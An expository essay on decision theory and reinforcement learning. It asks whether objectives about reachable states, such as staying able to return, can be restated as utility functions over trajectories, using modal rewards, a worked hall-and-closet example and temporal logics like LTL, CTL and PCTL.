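# Do objectives over reachable states reduce to utility maximization over trajectories?

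## What are the two kinds of objective, and what would count as a translation?

In decision theory and reinforcement learning, an objective is a rule that ranks the ways an agent might behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard view that an agent's beliefs and values together determine what it chooses, which leaves open what the values may be about. Most formal work takes them to be about what happens, and assigns a worth to each course of events that could follow from the agent's actions. But people also give instructions about what an agent could still do, whether or not it ever does it, such as "keep a way back open" or "keep as many places as possible within reach." The question is whether instructions like these can be restated as utility functions over courses of events.

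### Scoring what happens

The usual model is the Markov decision process. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. An environment has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states and a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. The transition function determines what is possible, such as whether a door opens from only one side.

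A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while other policies may depend on the whole history. Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions that actually occur.

A Markov reward R puts a number on each step, and the number depends only on that step's state and action (some papers add the next state). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. The return of a trajectory is then

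G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

and the score of a policy, J(π), is the expected return over the trajectories it might produce. The same score comes out another way. Count how often the policy makes each transition, in expectation and with later occurrences discounted, multiply each count by its reward, and add up. These counts are the policy's occupancy measure. Either way J ranks all policies, the clumsy ones included, and that ranking is the policy ordering.

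A utility over trajectories is more general: it can be any function that assigns each trajectory a number, and the agent maximizes its expected value. Every discounted Markov reward yields such a utility, namely G, but some utilities match no Markov reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return is the other rescaled and shifted. So no Markov reward matches the utility of an agent with diminishing returns to reward, whose utility is the logarithm of G. "All conceivable trajectories" includes ones that a given environment rules out, and they note that the restriction can fail to hold in some environments, such as tree-shaped ones.

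Rewards can express more utilities when they can depend on the whole history. The forum post *Utility versus Reward function* shows that history-based rewards and utilities are equivalent when the agent acts for a known, finite number of steps. With an infinite horizon, every bounded discounted reward still has an equivalent utility, but the post's construction does not produce an equivalent reward for some utilities. For example, if the utility is 1 when the agent never takes a certain action and 0 otherwise, the constructed reward can be zero at every step.

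The usual justification for maximizing an expected value is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, extend to agents that act many times. The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over a set of outcomes. The preferences must be complete (any two lotteries can be compared) and transitive. They must be continuous: if L is at least as good as M and M at least as good as N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. They must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing L and M with the same third lottery in the same proportion never changes which is better. Preferences meet these four axioms if and only if some utility function on outcomes represents them by its expected value, and that function is unique up to scaling and shifting. The theorem takes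 the set of outcomes as given. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use finite trajectories as the outcomes, and note in a footnote that the transition probabilities then only determine which trajectories are possible and so belong in the set.

### Scoring what could happen

An option-based objective depends on which states or outcomes the agent could still reach. Skalse and Abate introduce the idea with the philosophical distinction between categorical facts, which are about what is so, and modal facts, which are about what is possible. It is a categorical fact that nothing travels faster than light, and a stronger, modal fact that nothing *can*. On their account, rewards concern categorical facts, while an instruction such as "you should always be able to return to the start state" concerns modal ones. They formalize the idea as a modal reward, a function R◇(s, a, τ) of the state, the action and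 the transition function. One of their examples gives 1 for reaching a goal state and −1 for entering a state from which the agent cannot return to the start state.

Objectives over reachable states are appealing partly for practical reasons. A designer who trains an agent in an imperfect simulation may prefer "never enter a state from which an unsafe state is quickly reachable" to "never enter an unsafe state", because the simulation may understate the risk. Objectives of this kind can also count reachable states, and they extend to graded measures such as empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes.

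Two other things look like option-based objectives but are not. One is the reach-the-goal objective, which requires a run to actually visit some state. Verification papers call this "reachability", a confusing name here because the objective concerns what happens rather than what could happen. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences in time, has an operator for "eventually". *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) treats a formula of this logic as true or false of a single trajectory, and defines a policy's score as the probability that the formula is true. An agent that walks into a garden and sits there forever, with the gate open behind it, fails "eventually return" but satisfies "stay able to return".

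An agent can also value options only as means to an end. Suppose an agent wants a coat that will arrive in the hall tomorrow. It will avoid getting locked in a closet today, but only because being locked in would keep it from getting the coat. If no coat were coming, the lock wouldn't matter to it. An option-based objective, by contrast, assigns a lower value to being locked in even if the agent would never have tried to open the door.

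### The hall, the closet and the garden

To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent starts in a hall, where it can stay, enter a closet or enter a garden. From the garden, it can stay or return to the hall. In environment 1, the closet door latches permanently, so trying the door leaves the agent in the closet. In environment 2, the door opens from inside. The two environments have the same states and actions and differ only in their transition functions.

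Each step in the closet gets a reward of 1, and each step from which the hall is unreachable gets a penalty of 2. The discount factor is 0.9. Nothing in this house is random, so "unreachable" needs no probability threshold and means that no sequence of actions leads back to the hall. The modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) is 1 if s is the closet and 0 otherwise, minus 2 if the hall is unreachable from s under τ.

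A step in the closet therefore nets −1 in environment 1 and +1 in environment 2. An agent that enters at once stands in the hall at step 0 and in the closet from step 1 onward, and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … comes to 9. Four policies are enough to see the pattern:

| Policy | Environment 1 (door latches) | Environment 2 (door opens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the garden and stay | 0 | 0 |
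| Enter the closet and stay | −9 | 9 |
| Enter the closet, try to leave at once, repeat | −9 | about 4.7 |

An agent does best by staying out of the closet in environment 1, and by going in and never coming out in environment 2.

The agent that enters the closet and stays there goes through the same states and takes the same actions in both houses, so its trajectory is the same. The total is −9 in one house and 9 in the other, but the trajectory doesn't record which door it was.

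An objective that counted reachable states would also distinguish the two environments. From the hall or the garden, the agent can reach all three states in both environments. From the closet, it can reach only one state in environment 1 (the closet itself) but all three in environment 2.

### What a translation might preserve

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) compares goals with sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event, and two goals might likewise differ in form but mean the same thing. Its example is potential-based reward shaping, a technique from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The technique takes any bounded function Φ on states and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀). No policy can influence the starting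 state, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount and the ordering of policies doesn't change. At least some rewritings therefore pass a very strict test, which is to preserve that ordering under any transition function. It seems reasonable to ask how strict a test an option-based objective can pass.

The weakest test requires only that the translation have the same optimal policy. This is too weak to be informative because, as Skalse and Abate observe, any stationary deterministic policy can be made optimal by giving reward 0 when the agent does what the policy would do and −1 when it does anything else. The policy may not be the only optimal one, since no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. But this reward still produces the desired behavior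 from any starting state, while preserving nothing of the original objective except the policy it selects.

In the house example, the trick preserves the best policy but changes how worse behavior is ranked. "Stay in the hall" is optimal in environment 1. Suppose we apply the trick to a policy that stays in the hall, walks back if it finds itself in the garden, and stays if it finds itself in the closet. Under the new reward, entering the garden and staying there scores −10, with a penalty of 1 for going in and 9 more for failing to come back. Entering the latched closet and staying there scores only −1. The original objective reverses this ranking, giving the garden 0 and the closet −9. An agent that learned the best policy perfectly would behave well under either objective, but one that fell somewhat short under the new reward could end up locked in the closet.

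Skalse and Abate, and later Subramani and colleagues, require a translation to preserve the whole ordering of policies, not just the optimal ones, because finding an optimal policy is often infeasible in a complex environment. The objective therefore has to rank correctly the mediocre policies that training is likely to produce. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a standard grid world that contains a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal quickly" specifies the best behavior but does not specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing still. They also study an intermediate standard, in which a task is a set of acceptable policies and a reward must make exactly those policies optimal.

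Skalse and Abate call two objectives contingently equivalent if they rank all policies alike in one given environment, and robustly equivalent if they do so in every environment. Robust equivalence is stronger than what Subramani and colleagues mean when they say that one formalism can express another in all environments, because they allow a different specification for each environment. Robust equivalence requires a single specification, fixed before the environment is known. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate have a theorem on which of the two equivalences modal rewards can achieve.

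A translation must also specify what the utility function takes as input. The input could be a trajectory alone, or an extended outcome that combines a trajectory with something outside it, such as the transition function or the list of options the agent had. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't settle this choice, because it takes the set of outcomes as given. *Utility versus Reward function* defines utility on whole "worlds", which already go somewhat beyond trajectories because many worlds can share one history of actions and observations.

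A proof that an option-based objective has no Markov reward doesn't by itself show that it has no utility over trajectories, and only the latter would distinguish it from objectives about what happens. Markov rewards also fail to express many tasks that have nothing to do with options. For example, "always move in the same direction" is only about what happens, but in a grid world where the state is just the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the optimal policies exactly those that do this. A utility over trajectories can express the task by giving 1 to the runs that keep to one direction and 0 to the rest.

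The question has three possible answers. *Full reduction* is the view that an option-based objective is just a utility function over ordinary trajectories, written in a different form. *Reduction with extended outcomes* is the view that trajectories alone are not enough, but expected utility can still represent the objective once the description of an outcome includes the right extra facts. *No reduction* is the view that no such rewriting recovers the objective. The answer may differ between objectives and between grades of translation.

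## Can one utility function replace an option-based objective in one environment, and in all?

In one known environment, an ordinary reward can always replace a modal reward. A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) has three inputs. Once the environment fixes the transition function τ, only the state and action can vary, which leaves a Markov reward that Skalse and Abate write as R◇τ(s, a). Every policy gets the same score from R◇τ as from R◇, so the two rank all policies alike. This proves the first half of their Theorem 3, that for any modal reward and any transition function, some ordinary reward is contingently equivalent to the modal one. They put no limit on how R◇ may use τ, so the result covers being able to return, counting reachable states, and anything else one can calculate from τ for a given state and action.

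In the house with the latching door (environment 1), the replacement reward is −1 for each step in the closet and 0 for every other step. In the house where the door opens from inside (environment 2), it is +1 for each step in the closet and 0 otherwise. Neither reward has a term for doors or for getting back to the hall, so someone who saw only one of them might take it for a dislike of closets (environment 1) or a fondness for them (environment 2).

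The proof works because what an agent *could* reach from a state depends only on the state and on τ. What it *would* do there also depends on its policy. Suppose a designer wants an agent that would walk out of the closet if it were ever inside. Two policies in environment 2 might both stay in the hall forever, although one would leave the closet and the other would sit in it. No reward can give the first a higher expected return, because the two differ only in a state that neither reaches. Subramani and colleagues prove that even combining many expected returns, in any way at all, cannot separate policies that agree in every state they might visit. So even in one environment, the first half of the theorem doesn't extend to objectives about what an agent would do in states it never reaches.

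### Across all environments

Skalse and Abate call a modal reward R◇ vacuous if a single ordinary reward R ranks all policies the same way as R◇τ for every τ. They prove in the second half of Theorem 3 that only a vacuous modal reward can be robustly equivalent to an ordinary reward.

This follows almost immediately from the definition. Suppose some R is robustly equivalent to R◇. Then R and R◇τ rank all policies alike under every τ, which is what it means for R◇ to be vacuous. So if R◇ isn't vacuous, there is no such R. The theorem doesn't show which instructions are vacuous, so each one needs a separate argument.

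A modal reward can depend on τ and still be vacuous. As Skalse and Abate note, R◇τ may be R multiplied by a positive number that varies with τ, or it may differ from R by potential-based shaping, because neither change affects how policies rank. A designer who wants an agent to keep many states within reach can easily introduce such shaping by accident. Let N(s) be the number of states reachable from s, and suppose the agent receives a reward of γN(s′) − N(s) for each move from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping with N as Φ, so the discounted sum of these rewards is always −N(s₀), even though they seem to reward gaining options and penalize losing them.

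In environment 1, N is 3 in the hall and 1 in the closet. With γ at 0.9, an agent that enters the closet gets 0.9 × 1 − 3 = −2.1 for that step. It then gets −0.1 per step, which adds a discounted −0.9, for a total of −3. An agent that stays in the hall gets 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 per step, which also comes to −3 with discounting. This objective therefore scores keeping all options the same as losing nearly all of them. If the designer drops the factor γ and rewards the agent with N(s′) − N(s), entering the closet scores −2 and staying in the hall scores 0, so the objective favors staying in the hall.

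The original house objective is not vacuous. To show this for Markov rewards, it's enough to count steps. An agent that stays in the hall makes the step (hall, stay) 10 times in discounted terms. An agent that enters the closet and stays makes the step (hall, enter) once and the step (closet, stay) 9 times. These counts are the same in both houses. In environment 1, a suitable reward must satisfy

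10 · R(hall, stay) > R(hall, enter) + 9 · R(closet, stay)

and in environment 2 it must satisfy the same inequality with "<" in place of ">". No R does both.

Abel and colleagues use inequalities of this kind to design rewards automatically. Their algorithm calculates how often each relevant policy makes each step, turns the desired comparisons into linear constraints on the reward, and solves for a reward that meets them. They show that for any finite set of environments with the same states and actions, the algorithm can find a single reward that works in all of them, if one exists, in polynomial time. They also prove that sometimes no such reward exists, but that proof concerns a task that stays the same across environments, such as a fixed set of acceptable policies. In the house, the desired ranking reverses when the door changes. This is a more basic obstacle, and it remains even if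 rewards are replaced with something more flexible.

### No utility over trajectories works either

The problem is not confined to Markov rewards: no utility over trajectories can replace the house objective in both environments.

In both environments, an agent that stays in the hall produces a trajectory ξ_H with certainty, and an agent that enters the closet and stays there produces a trajectory ξ_C with certainty. For any utility U over trajectories, the expected utilities of these two policies are therefore U(ξ_H) and U(ξ_C) in both environments. The original objective gives staying in the hall a value of 0 in both environments, and gives entering the closet −9 in environment 1 and 9 in environment 2. No U can reproduce both rankings, because U(ξ_C) would have to be both less than and greater than U(ξ_H).

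The argument holds for any U. U could depend on the whole history, be discontinuous or uncomputable, or be the truth value of a formula of linear temporal logic.

Giving up expected values wouldn't help. Subramani and colleagues describe an objective that no utility over trajectories can express even in one environment: make a certain trajectory occur with probability at least 0.5, and treat any higher probability as no better. Any utility that rewards the trajectory also rewards raising its probability above 0.5. But this objective still depends only on the probability distribution over trajectories. Each of the two policies produces the same distribution in both houses, so the objective ranks them the same way in both. None of the 17 formalisms they compare could express the house objective if its specification had to stay the same when the door changed. That includes the most permissive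 one, which lists all policies in order of preference. The two houses have the same policies, so a fixed list would put them in the same order in both.

Within each house, the preferences are rational in the von Neumann-Morgenstern sense. They satisfy all four axioms because they come from maximizing an expected sum of rewards. But the theorem is about one preference relation over one set of lotteries. The two houses give different preference relations over the same lotteries, and no single utility function on trajectories represents both.

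If the agent enters the closet and tries to leave, it goes from hall to closet to hall in environment 2, and from hall to closet to closet in environment 1. A utility can give these trajectories different values. Like the original objective, it can give about 4.7 to an agent that keeps going in and out, and −9 to an agent that enters and keeps pushing at a door that never opens. A utility over trajectories can therefore be right about every run in which the agent tries to leave the closet at least once. It must be wrong in one of the environments only on runs in which the agent enters and never tries to leave, because those trajectories don't record whether it could have left. An instruction to "stay able to return" differs from an instruction to return on those same runs.

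### What to add to the outcome

The counterexample suggests its own repair. If the trajectory doesn't record which door it was, the description of the outcome can. Let an extended outcome be a pair (τ, ξ) of a transition function and a trajectory, and define

U⁺(τ, ξ) = R◇(s₀, a₀, τ) + γR◇(s₁, a₁, τ) + γ²R◇(s₂, a₂, τ) + …

Then U⁺ gives −9 to ξ_C with the latching door and 9 to ξ_C with the other door. In any environment, a policy's expected U⁺ equals its score under the modal reward. So a single function, fixed before anyone knows the environment, ranks all policies correctly in every environment.

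An agent can influence ξ but not τ, so within any one environment only U⁺(τ, ·) matters, and U⁺ amounts to a separate utility for each environment, combined into one function. If the agent knows which environment it is in, the objection that U⁺ is really many utilities under one name has some force. The objection is weaker if the agent is unsure, because the agent then has to weigh a loss in one environment against a gain in another, which requires a common scale.

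A smaller repair adds to each state the set of states reachable from it. In environment 1, the closet becomes (closet, {closet}), and in environment 2 it becomes (closet, {hall, closet, garden}). The reward is 1 for a step in the closet, minus 2 if the hall is missing from the set. This is an ordinary Markov reward, and the same one works in both environments. The extension doesn't increase the number of states within an environment, since each state has exactly one reachable set under a given τ, whereas adding the history to the state would create a new state for every possible past.

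Reachable sets are enough for instructions that depend only on what is possible, such as whether the agent can return, how many states it can reach, or whether an unsafe state is within reach. Instructions about how easily the agent can reach a state need more information. A closet door that opens on 99 tries out of 100 and one that opens on 1 try out of 100 both leave the hall reachable, so the reachable sets are the same, but a designer who wants the agent to be able to get out quickly would much prefer the first door. Likewise, "never enter a state from which an unsafe state is *quickly* reachable" requires at least the number of steps to the unsafe state. Skalse and Abate propose a richer extension, in which the reward can depend on the best score the agent could achieve on various side tasks, such as getting back to the start.

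The pair (τ, ξ) covers all of these and every other modal reward. It also covers objectives that aren't sums over steps, such as the smallest number of states within reach at any point in a run. It doesn't cover rules that set a threshold on probabilities, because these still aren't expected values, or objectives that depend on what the agent would do in states it never visits, because that appears in neither τ nor ξ. If an objective also depends on what the agent believes, or on what would have happened under some other policy that τ doesn't specify, the outcome has to include that too.

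### An agent that doesn't know its environment

So far, whoever evaluates the policies has known the agent's environment. Suppose instead that the agent starts with a fixed prior p(τ) over possible environments τ and learns about τ only from what happens to it. Then a utility over ordinary histories can replace the extended utility.

Let h be the full history of a run. By Bayes' rule, the probability of τ given h is proportional to the prior p(τ) times the probability of h under τ. The latter is a product of three kinds of factors: the probability of the starting state, the probability τ(s′ | s, a) of each move, and the probability with which the policy chose each action. The agent chooses its actions on the basis of the history so far and doesn't otherwise know τ, so the policy's factors are the same for every τ. They cancel when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and so does the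 factor for the starting state if all the environments begin in the same way. That leaves

P(τ | h) ∝ p(τ) · τ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · τ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

which does not depend on the policy. If two agents with the same prior follow different policies and happen to go through the same history, they end up with the same beliefs about the environment.

Now average the extended utility over these beliefs:

Ū(h) = Σ P(τ | h) · U⁺(τ, h), summed over all τ.

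Ū takes only the history as input, and it is the same function for every policy. By the law of total expectation, the expected value of Ū under any policy equals the expected value of U⁺ under that policy. So for a fixed prior, maximizing the extended utility and maximizing Ū are the same thing, and they agree on the score of every policy, good or bad. (An endless history can have probability zero, which makes conditioning on it delicate. For a modal reward with bounded values, one can avoid the problem by replacing the reward at each step with its expected value given the history up to that step, and then adding up with discounting. The expected totals are the same.)

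Suppose the agent in the house thinks the door is equally likely to latch or not. If it enters the closet and never tries the door, it learns nothing about the latch, so Ū(ξ_C) is ½ × (−9) + ½ × 9 = 0. If it tries the door, the first attempt shows whether the door latches, and Ū equals the original score for the house it is in. The table compares this agent with one that starts out thinking there is only a 10% chance of a latch.

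| What happens | Probability of a latch afterwards | Ū with a 50% prior | Ū with a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in the hall | Same as before | 0 | 0 |
| Agent enters the closet and never tries the door | Same as before | 0 | 7.2 |
| Agent enters, and the door never opens however often it tries | 100% | −9 | −9 |
| Agent enters, gets out, and keeps repeating this | 0% | About 4.7 | About 4.7 |

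With the 50% prior, entering the closet and staying there is exactly as good as staying in the hall. Entering and trying the door over and over is worse, at about −2.1, the average of −9 and 4.7. Trying the door just once, then going back in to stay if it opens, is still worse than not trying it. This policy scores −9 in environment 1 and about 8.2 in environment 2, for an average of about −0.4. If the door opens, the agent spends a step outside the closet, and if it doesn't, the agent is already locked in and can't use what it has learned.

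The prior matters only for the run in which the agent never tries the door. If q is the prior probability of a latch, the value of that run is 9 × (1 − 2q), which is positive when q is below one half and negative when it is above. As before, the trajectory doesn't show which kind of door it was, so its utility has to depend on the prior. An agent with a different prior therefore needs a different utility over histories. Contingent equivalence is the special case in which the prior assigns probability 1 to one environment.

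The Bayesian translation also doesn't reproduce the ranking of policies within each house. In environment 1, the original objective scores entering and staying 9 points below staying in the hall, but with the 50% prior, Ū gives them the same score. Ū preserves the value of each policy before anyone knows which house it is. That seems right for an agent that has to choose under uncertainty, but it is less useful to a designer who knows about the latch and wants to know how bad the agent's choice was.

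The common scale across environments also matters once the agent is uncertain which one it is in. Doubling all the scores in environment 1 makes no difference to a designer who cares only about how policies rank within each house, but it changes what the uncertain agent should do. Entering and staying would now be worth ½ × (−18) + ½ × 9 = −4.5, so the agent should stay out. Even a complete ranking of policies for every environment therefore doesn't determine what an agent should do under this uncertainty.

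The derivation requires the history to include everything the agent knows about τ. Suppose someone tells the agent what kind of door the closet has, the history doesn't record this, and the agent enters only when the door opens from inside. Then seeing the agent in the closet is evidence that the door opens from inside, which it wouldn't be if the agent always entered, so the policy's factors no longer cancel. Adding the message to the history fixes the problem.

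### Is it enough to get one environment right?

Skalse and Abate argue that contingent equivalence isn't good enough, because much of the point of reinforcement learning is to set an agent a task in an unknown environment. Anyone who can write out R◇τ for "you should always be able to return to the start state" must already know from which states the agent can return. Skalse and Abate doubt that a method that needs a model of the environment should count as reinforcement learning. Abel and colleagues similarly conclude from their result about several environments that the designer may have to know exactly which one the agent will be in.

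Learning the reward from feedback, instead of writing it by hand, doesn't remove the difficulty. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment may fail to pin down the reward that an agent needs in others. ("Multi-modal" here refers to kinds of feedback, not to modal rewards.) In a check on 200 random layouts, the amount of ambiguity left depended on the layout. In one pair of environments, teaching in the first gave a reward that worked in both, while teaching only in the second allowed rewards that could fail in the first. This ambiguity arises even though the setting has a true reward to find. In the house, no amount of feedback about how policies rank in environment 1 would let a learner distinguish a dislike of closets from a dislike of being locked in.

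One could reply that an agent always faces one actual environment, either a house where the door latches or one where it doesn't. If a reward ranks every policy correctly in the actual house, it is correct about everything the agent will ever do, so how it ranks policies in a house that doesn't exist might seem irrelevant.

This reply seems right for someone who knows the house and only wants to compare policies in it. It can even handle uncertainty about the door. We can include the type of door in the state, so that "closet with a latch" and "closet without a latch" are separate states, and use the starting distribution to set the probability of each type. A single transition function then covers both houses, and the first half of Theorem 3 applies to it. The resulting Markov reward is −1 per step in a closet with a latch and +1 per step in a closet without one.

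But this uses the extended outcome again, because the trajectory now records the type of door at every step. The modeler chooses what to include in the state and what to leave in the laws by which states change. Moving the latch from the laws to the state turns a fact about what could happen into a fact about the current state. To that extent, whether an option-based objective is a utility over trajectories depends on how much the modeler puts into the states.

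The larger model doesn't work for every environment either, because its reward is correct only if a latch keeps the agent in. Suppose a second house has the same latch, but the agent there is strong enough to force the door. An agent that walks in and never touches the door has the same trajectory in both houses, even with the latch included in the state, yet the original objective again gives it −9 in one and 9 in the other. The modeler could add the agent's strength to the state, and then the condition of the hinges, but the same problem can recur until the states and the laws the designer already knows together determine everything the agent could do. A designer who trains an agent because nobody knows how the environment works does not know such laws.

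## Why can "always able to return" not be stated as a property of single runs?

Logicians who verify computer programs met the same difficulty decades ago, when they wanted to state requirements such as "an operator can always restart the system". They found that it matters whether a formula describes a single run or all the ways a run could continue.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, describes single runs. Its formulas combine basic facts, such as "the agent is in the hall", with operators for time. X p means that p holds at the next step, F p means that p holds now or at some later step, and G p means that p holds at every step from now on. The formula p U q means that q holds at some point and p holds until then. A system satisfies an LTL formula if every run it allows satisfies the formula.

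Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, describes a state and the tree of runs branching from it. Each operator for time has a quantifier in front, either A for "along every run from here" or E for "along at least one run from here". AF p means that the system is bound to reach p, and EF p means that it could. If p stands for "the agent is in the hall", then "always able to return to the hall" becomes AG EF p, which means that at every point of every run, some continuation leads to the hall. Replacing EF with AF gives AG AF p, which requires the agent to keep returning on every run. LTL can express this as GF p.

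### Deleting a move

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF p. To see why, take a system with two states. The agent starts in a closet, where p is false. It can stay there or move to the hall, where p is true and where it stays forever. The possible runs are "closet forever" and, for each n, "closet for n steps, then hall forever". AG EF p is true of this system because the agent can reach the hall from the closet, and p is already true in the hall.

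If we delete the move from the closet to the hall, only the run "closet forever" remains, and AG EF p is false. But "closet forever" was also a run of the first system. An LTL formula that is true of the first system is true on all its runs, including this one, so it is also true of the second system. It therefore can't be equivalent to AG EF p, which is true of the first system and false of the second.

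The proof uses nothing specific to LTL. For any set of acceptable runs, a requirement that all runs belong to the set still holds when runs are removed, whereas removing an exit can take away an agent's ability to return. Requiring only that *some* run be acceptable doesn't work either, because such a requirement still holds when runs are added. A system that consists only of a hall satisfies AG EF p, but stops satisfying it if we add a move into a closet with no way out.

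Leslie Lamport compared the two views of time in 1980. "Sometime" and "not never" mean the same thing in linear time but can differ in branching time, because an event that isn't inevitable may still be possible. Emerson and Joseph Halpern later took up his comparison and proposed CTL*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL. Neither LTL nor CTL contains the other. For example, CTL can't express the LTL formula FG p, which means that p eventually becomes true and stays true.

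### Requirements on sets of runs

The computer security researchers Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider used the term *hyperproperties* for requirements on a whole set of runs. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of runs. A typical example is the requirement that changing a secret input never changes what the public sees. One can only check this by comparing runs.

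"Always able to return" is a hyperproperty of the environment if each run includes the full state at every step. It requires that for every run and every point on it, some run matches it up to that point and later reaches the hall. The number of states within reach also depends only on the set of all runs. So for objectives like these, an extended outcome could pair the actual trajectory with the set of runs the environment allows, instead of with the transition function τ.

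If runs record only part of the state, the set of runs may not be enough to determine whether the agent can always return. Suppose they record only whether the agent is in the hall. Add to the original two-state system a second closet that the agent can enter from the first and never leave. As before, the agent can stay out of the hall forever or arrive there after any number of steps, so the set of recorded runs is unchanged. But AG EF p is now false, because the agent can't return from the second closet. Requirements about how *easily* the agent can return need more than the set of runs even when runs record the full state, because the set doesn't include probabilities.

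### What does "able" range over?

"Able to return" can mean that the environment allows some sequence of actions that leads back, or that the agent's own policy has some chance of leading back. Either way, I take "always" to cover only the situations the agent's policy might lead to. Otherwise the agent in the house with the latching door would fail the requirement whatever it did, because it *could* walk into the closet.

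The house from the earlier sections separates the two readings:

| Policy | Latching door: environment allows return | Latching door: own policy may return | Opening door: environment allows return | Opening door: own policy may return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter the garden and stay | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Enter the closet and stay | No | No | Yes | No |
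| Enter the closet, try to leave at once, repeat | No | No | Yes | Yes |

An agent that enters the closet and stays there forever has only one run, which never returns to the hall. The agent fails the own-policy reading in both houses but passes the environment reading in the house where the door opens.

Modal rewards capture the environment reading, which is easy to check when the transition function τ is known. We mark the hall, then mark every state with a move into a marked state, and repeat the second step until nothing changes. This marks all three states with the opening door, but only the hall and the garden with the latching door. The requirement is then "always be in a marked state", which LTL can express. But the marks depend on τ, so they differ between the two houses.

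The own-policy reading depends only on the probabilities of the policy's trajectories, so it can't distinguish two houses in which those probabilities are the same. For policies with finite memory in a finite environment, it even reduces to a requirement about what happens, namely that the agent returns to the hall infinitely often with probability 1. In this case, there are finitely many combinations of state and memory. If the agent has some chance of returning from each one it might get into, there are a number n and a probability ε > 0 such that its chance of returning within n steps is always at least ε. Its chance of staying away for k·n steps is then at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so it returns infinitely often with probability 1. A utility of 1 for trajectories that visit the hall infinitely often, and 0 for the rest, therefore gives an expected value of 1 to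 exactly the policies that pass.

This fails with unlimited memory. Suppose the closet door opens, and an agent in the closet tries the door with probability 1/4 on the first step, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, and stays in the hall after leaving. The agent always has some chance of returning, so its policy passes, but it has about a 58% chance of never leaving. No utility over trajectories makes all the policies that pass, and only those, optimal. If this policy were optimal, the run in which the agent never leaves would need the highest achievable utility. Entering the closet and staying there would then be optimal too, although that policy fails.

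### Logics that fix the scope

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "along every run" and "along some run" with bounds on probability. "Always able to return" becomes G⁼¹ F^{>0} p, which means that with probability 1, at every step the agent has a positive probability of reaching the hall from its current situation. PCTL formulas are true or false of a Markov chain, a system in which only chance determines the next state. A policy turns a Markov decision process into such a chain, so the formula has the own-policy reading.

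One can also evaluate PCTL directly on a decision process, without fixing a policy. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2022) explains in a footnote how this kind of model checking differs from synthesis. In model checking, each probability operator has its own policy, while in synthesis one policy must serve for all of them. With separate policies, an agent that stays in the closet under one policy could count as able to return because another policy would take it out.

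Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which makes the scope depend on who acts. Its basic statement is that a given group of agents has a strategy that guarantees some result, whatever everyone else does. Suppose an agent is locked in the closet and a housemate holds the only key. CTL's EF p is true of the agent, because the housemate might open the door. The agent can't guarantee its return alone, but it can together with the housemate. *Stochastic game logic* (Baier, Brázdil and colleagues, 2012) combines ATL's statements about what a group can enforce with the probabilities of PCTL.

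### How hard is it to find a policy?

No algorithm can determine, for every PCTL requirement, whether any policy satisfies it. *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2006) proved this for policies that may depend on the whole history. The proof encodes a simple computer and relies on formulas that require an event to have a probability of exactly 5/8, though any other number strictly between 0 and 1 would work.

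In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) list the general problem as "Unknown" in a table but call it undecidable in their introduction. The introduction seems to be right, since the 2006 proof uses ordinary PCTL formulas and covers both deterministic and randomized policies. Results on satisfiability, the question of whether some Markov chain makes a given formula true, also support it, because satisfiability reduces to policy synthesis, as Bordais and colleagues note. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) proved satisfiability undecidable, and Chodil and Kučera (2025) strengthened the result in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*.

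Restricting the agent to deterministic policies without memory makes the problem NP-complete, because one can guess a policy and check it quickly. But the restriction can rule out every solution. Suppose an agent in the house with the opening door must always have some chance of visiting the closet and some chance of visiting the garden. Under a deterministic policy without memory, the agent makes the same choice every time it is in the hall, so it visits at most one of them, while an agent that alternates or tosses a coin meets the requirement.

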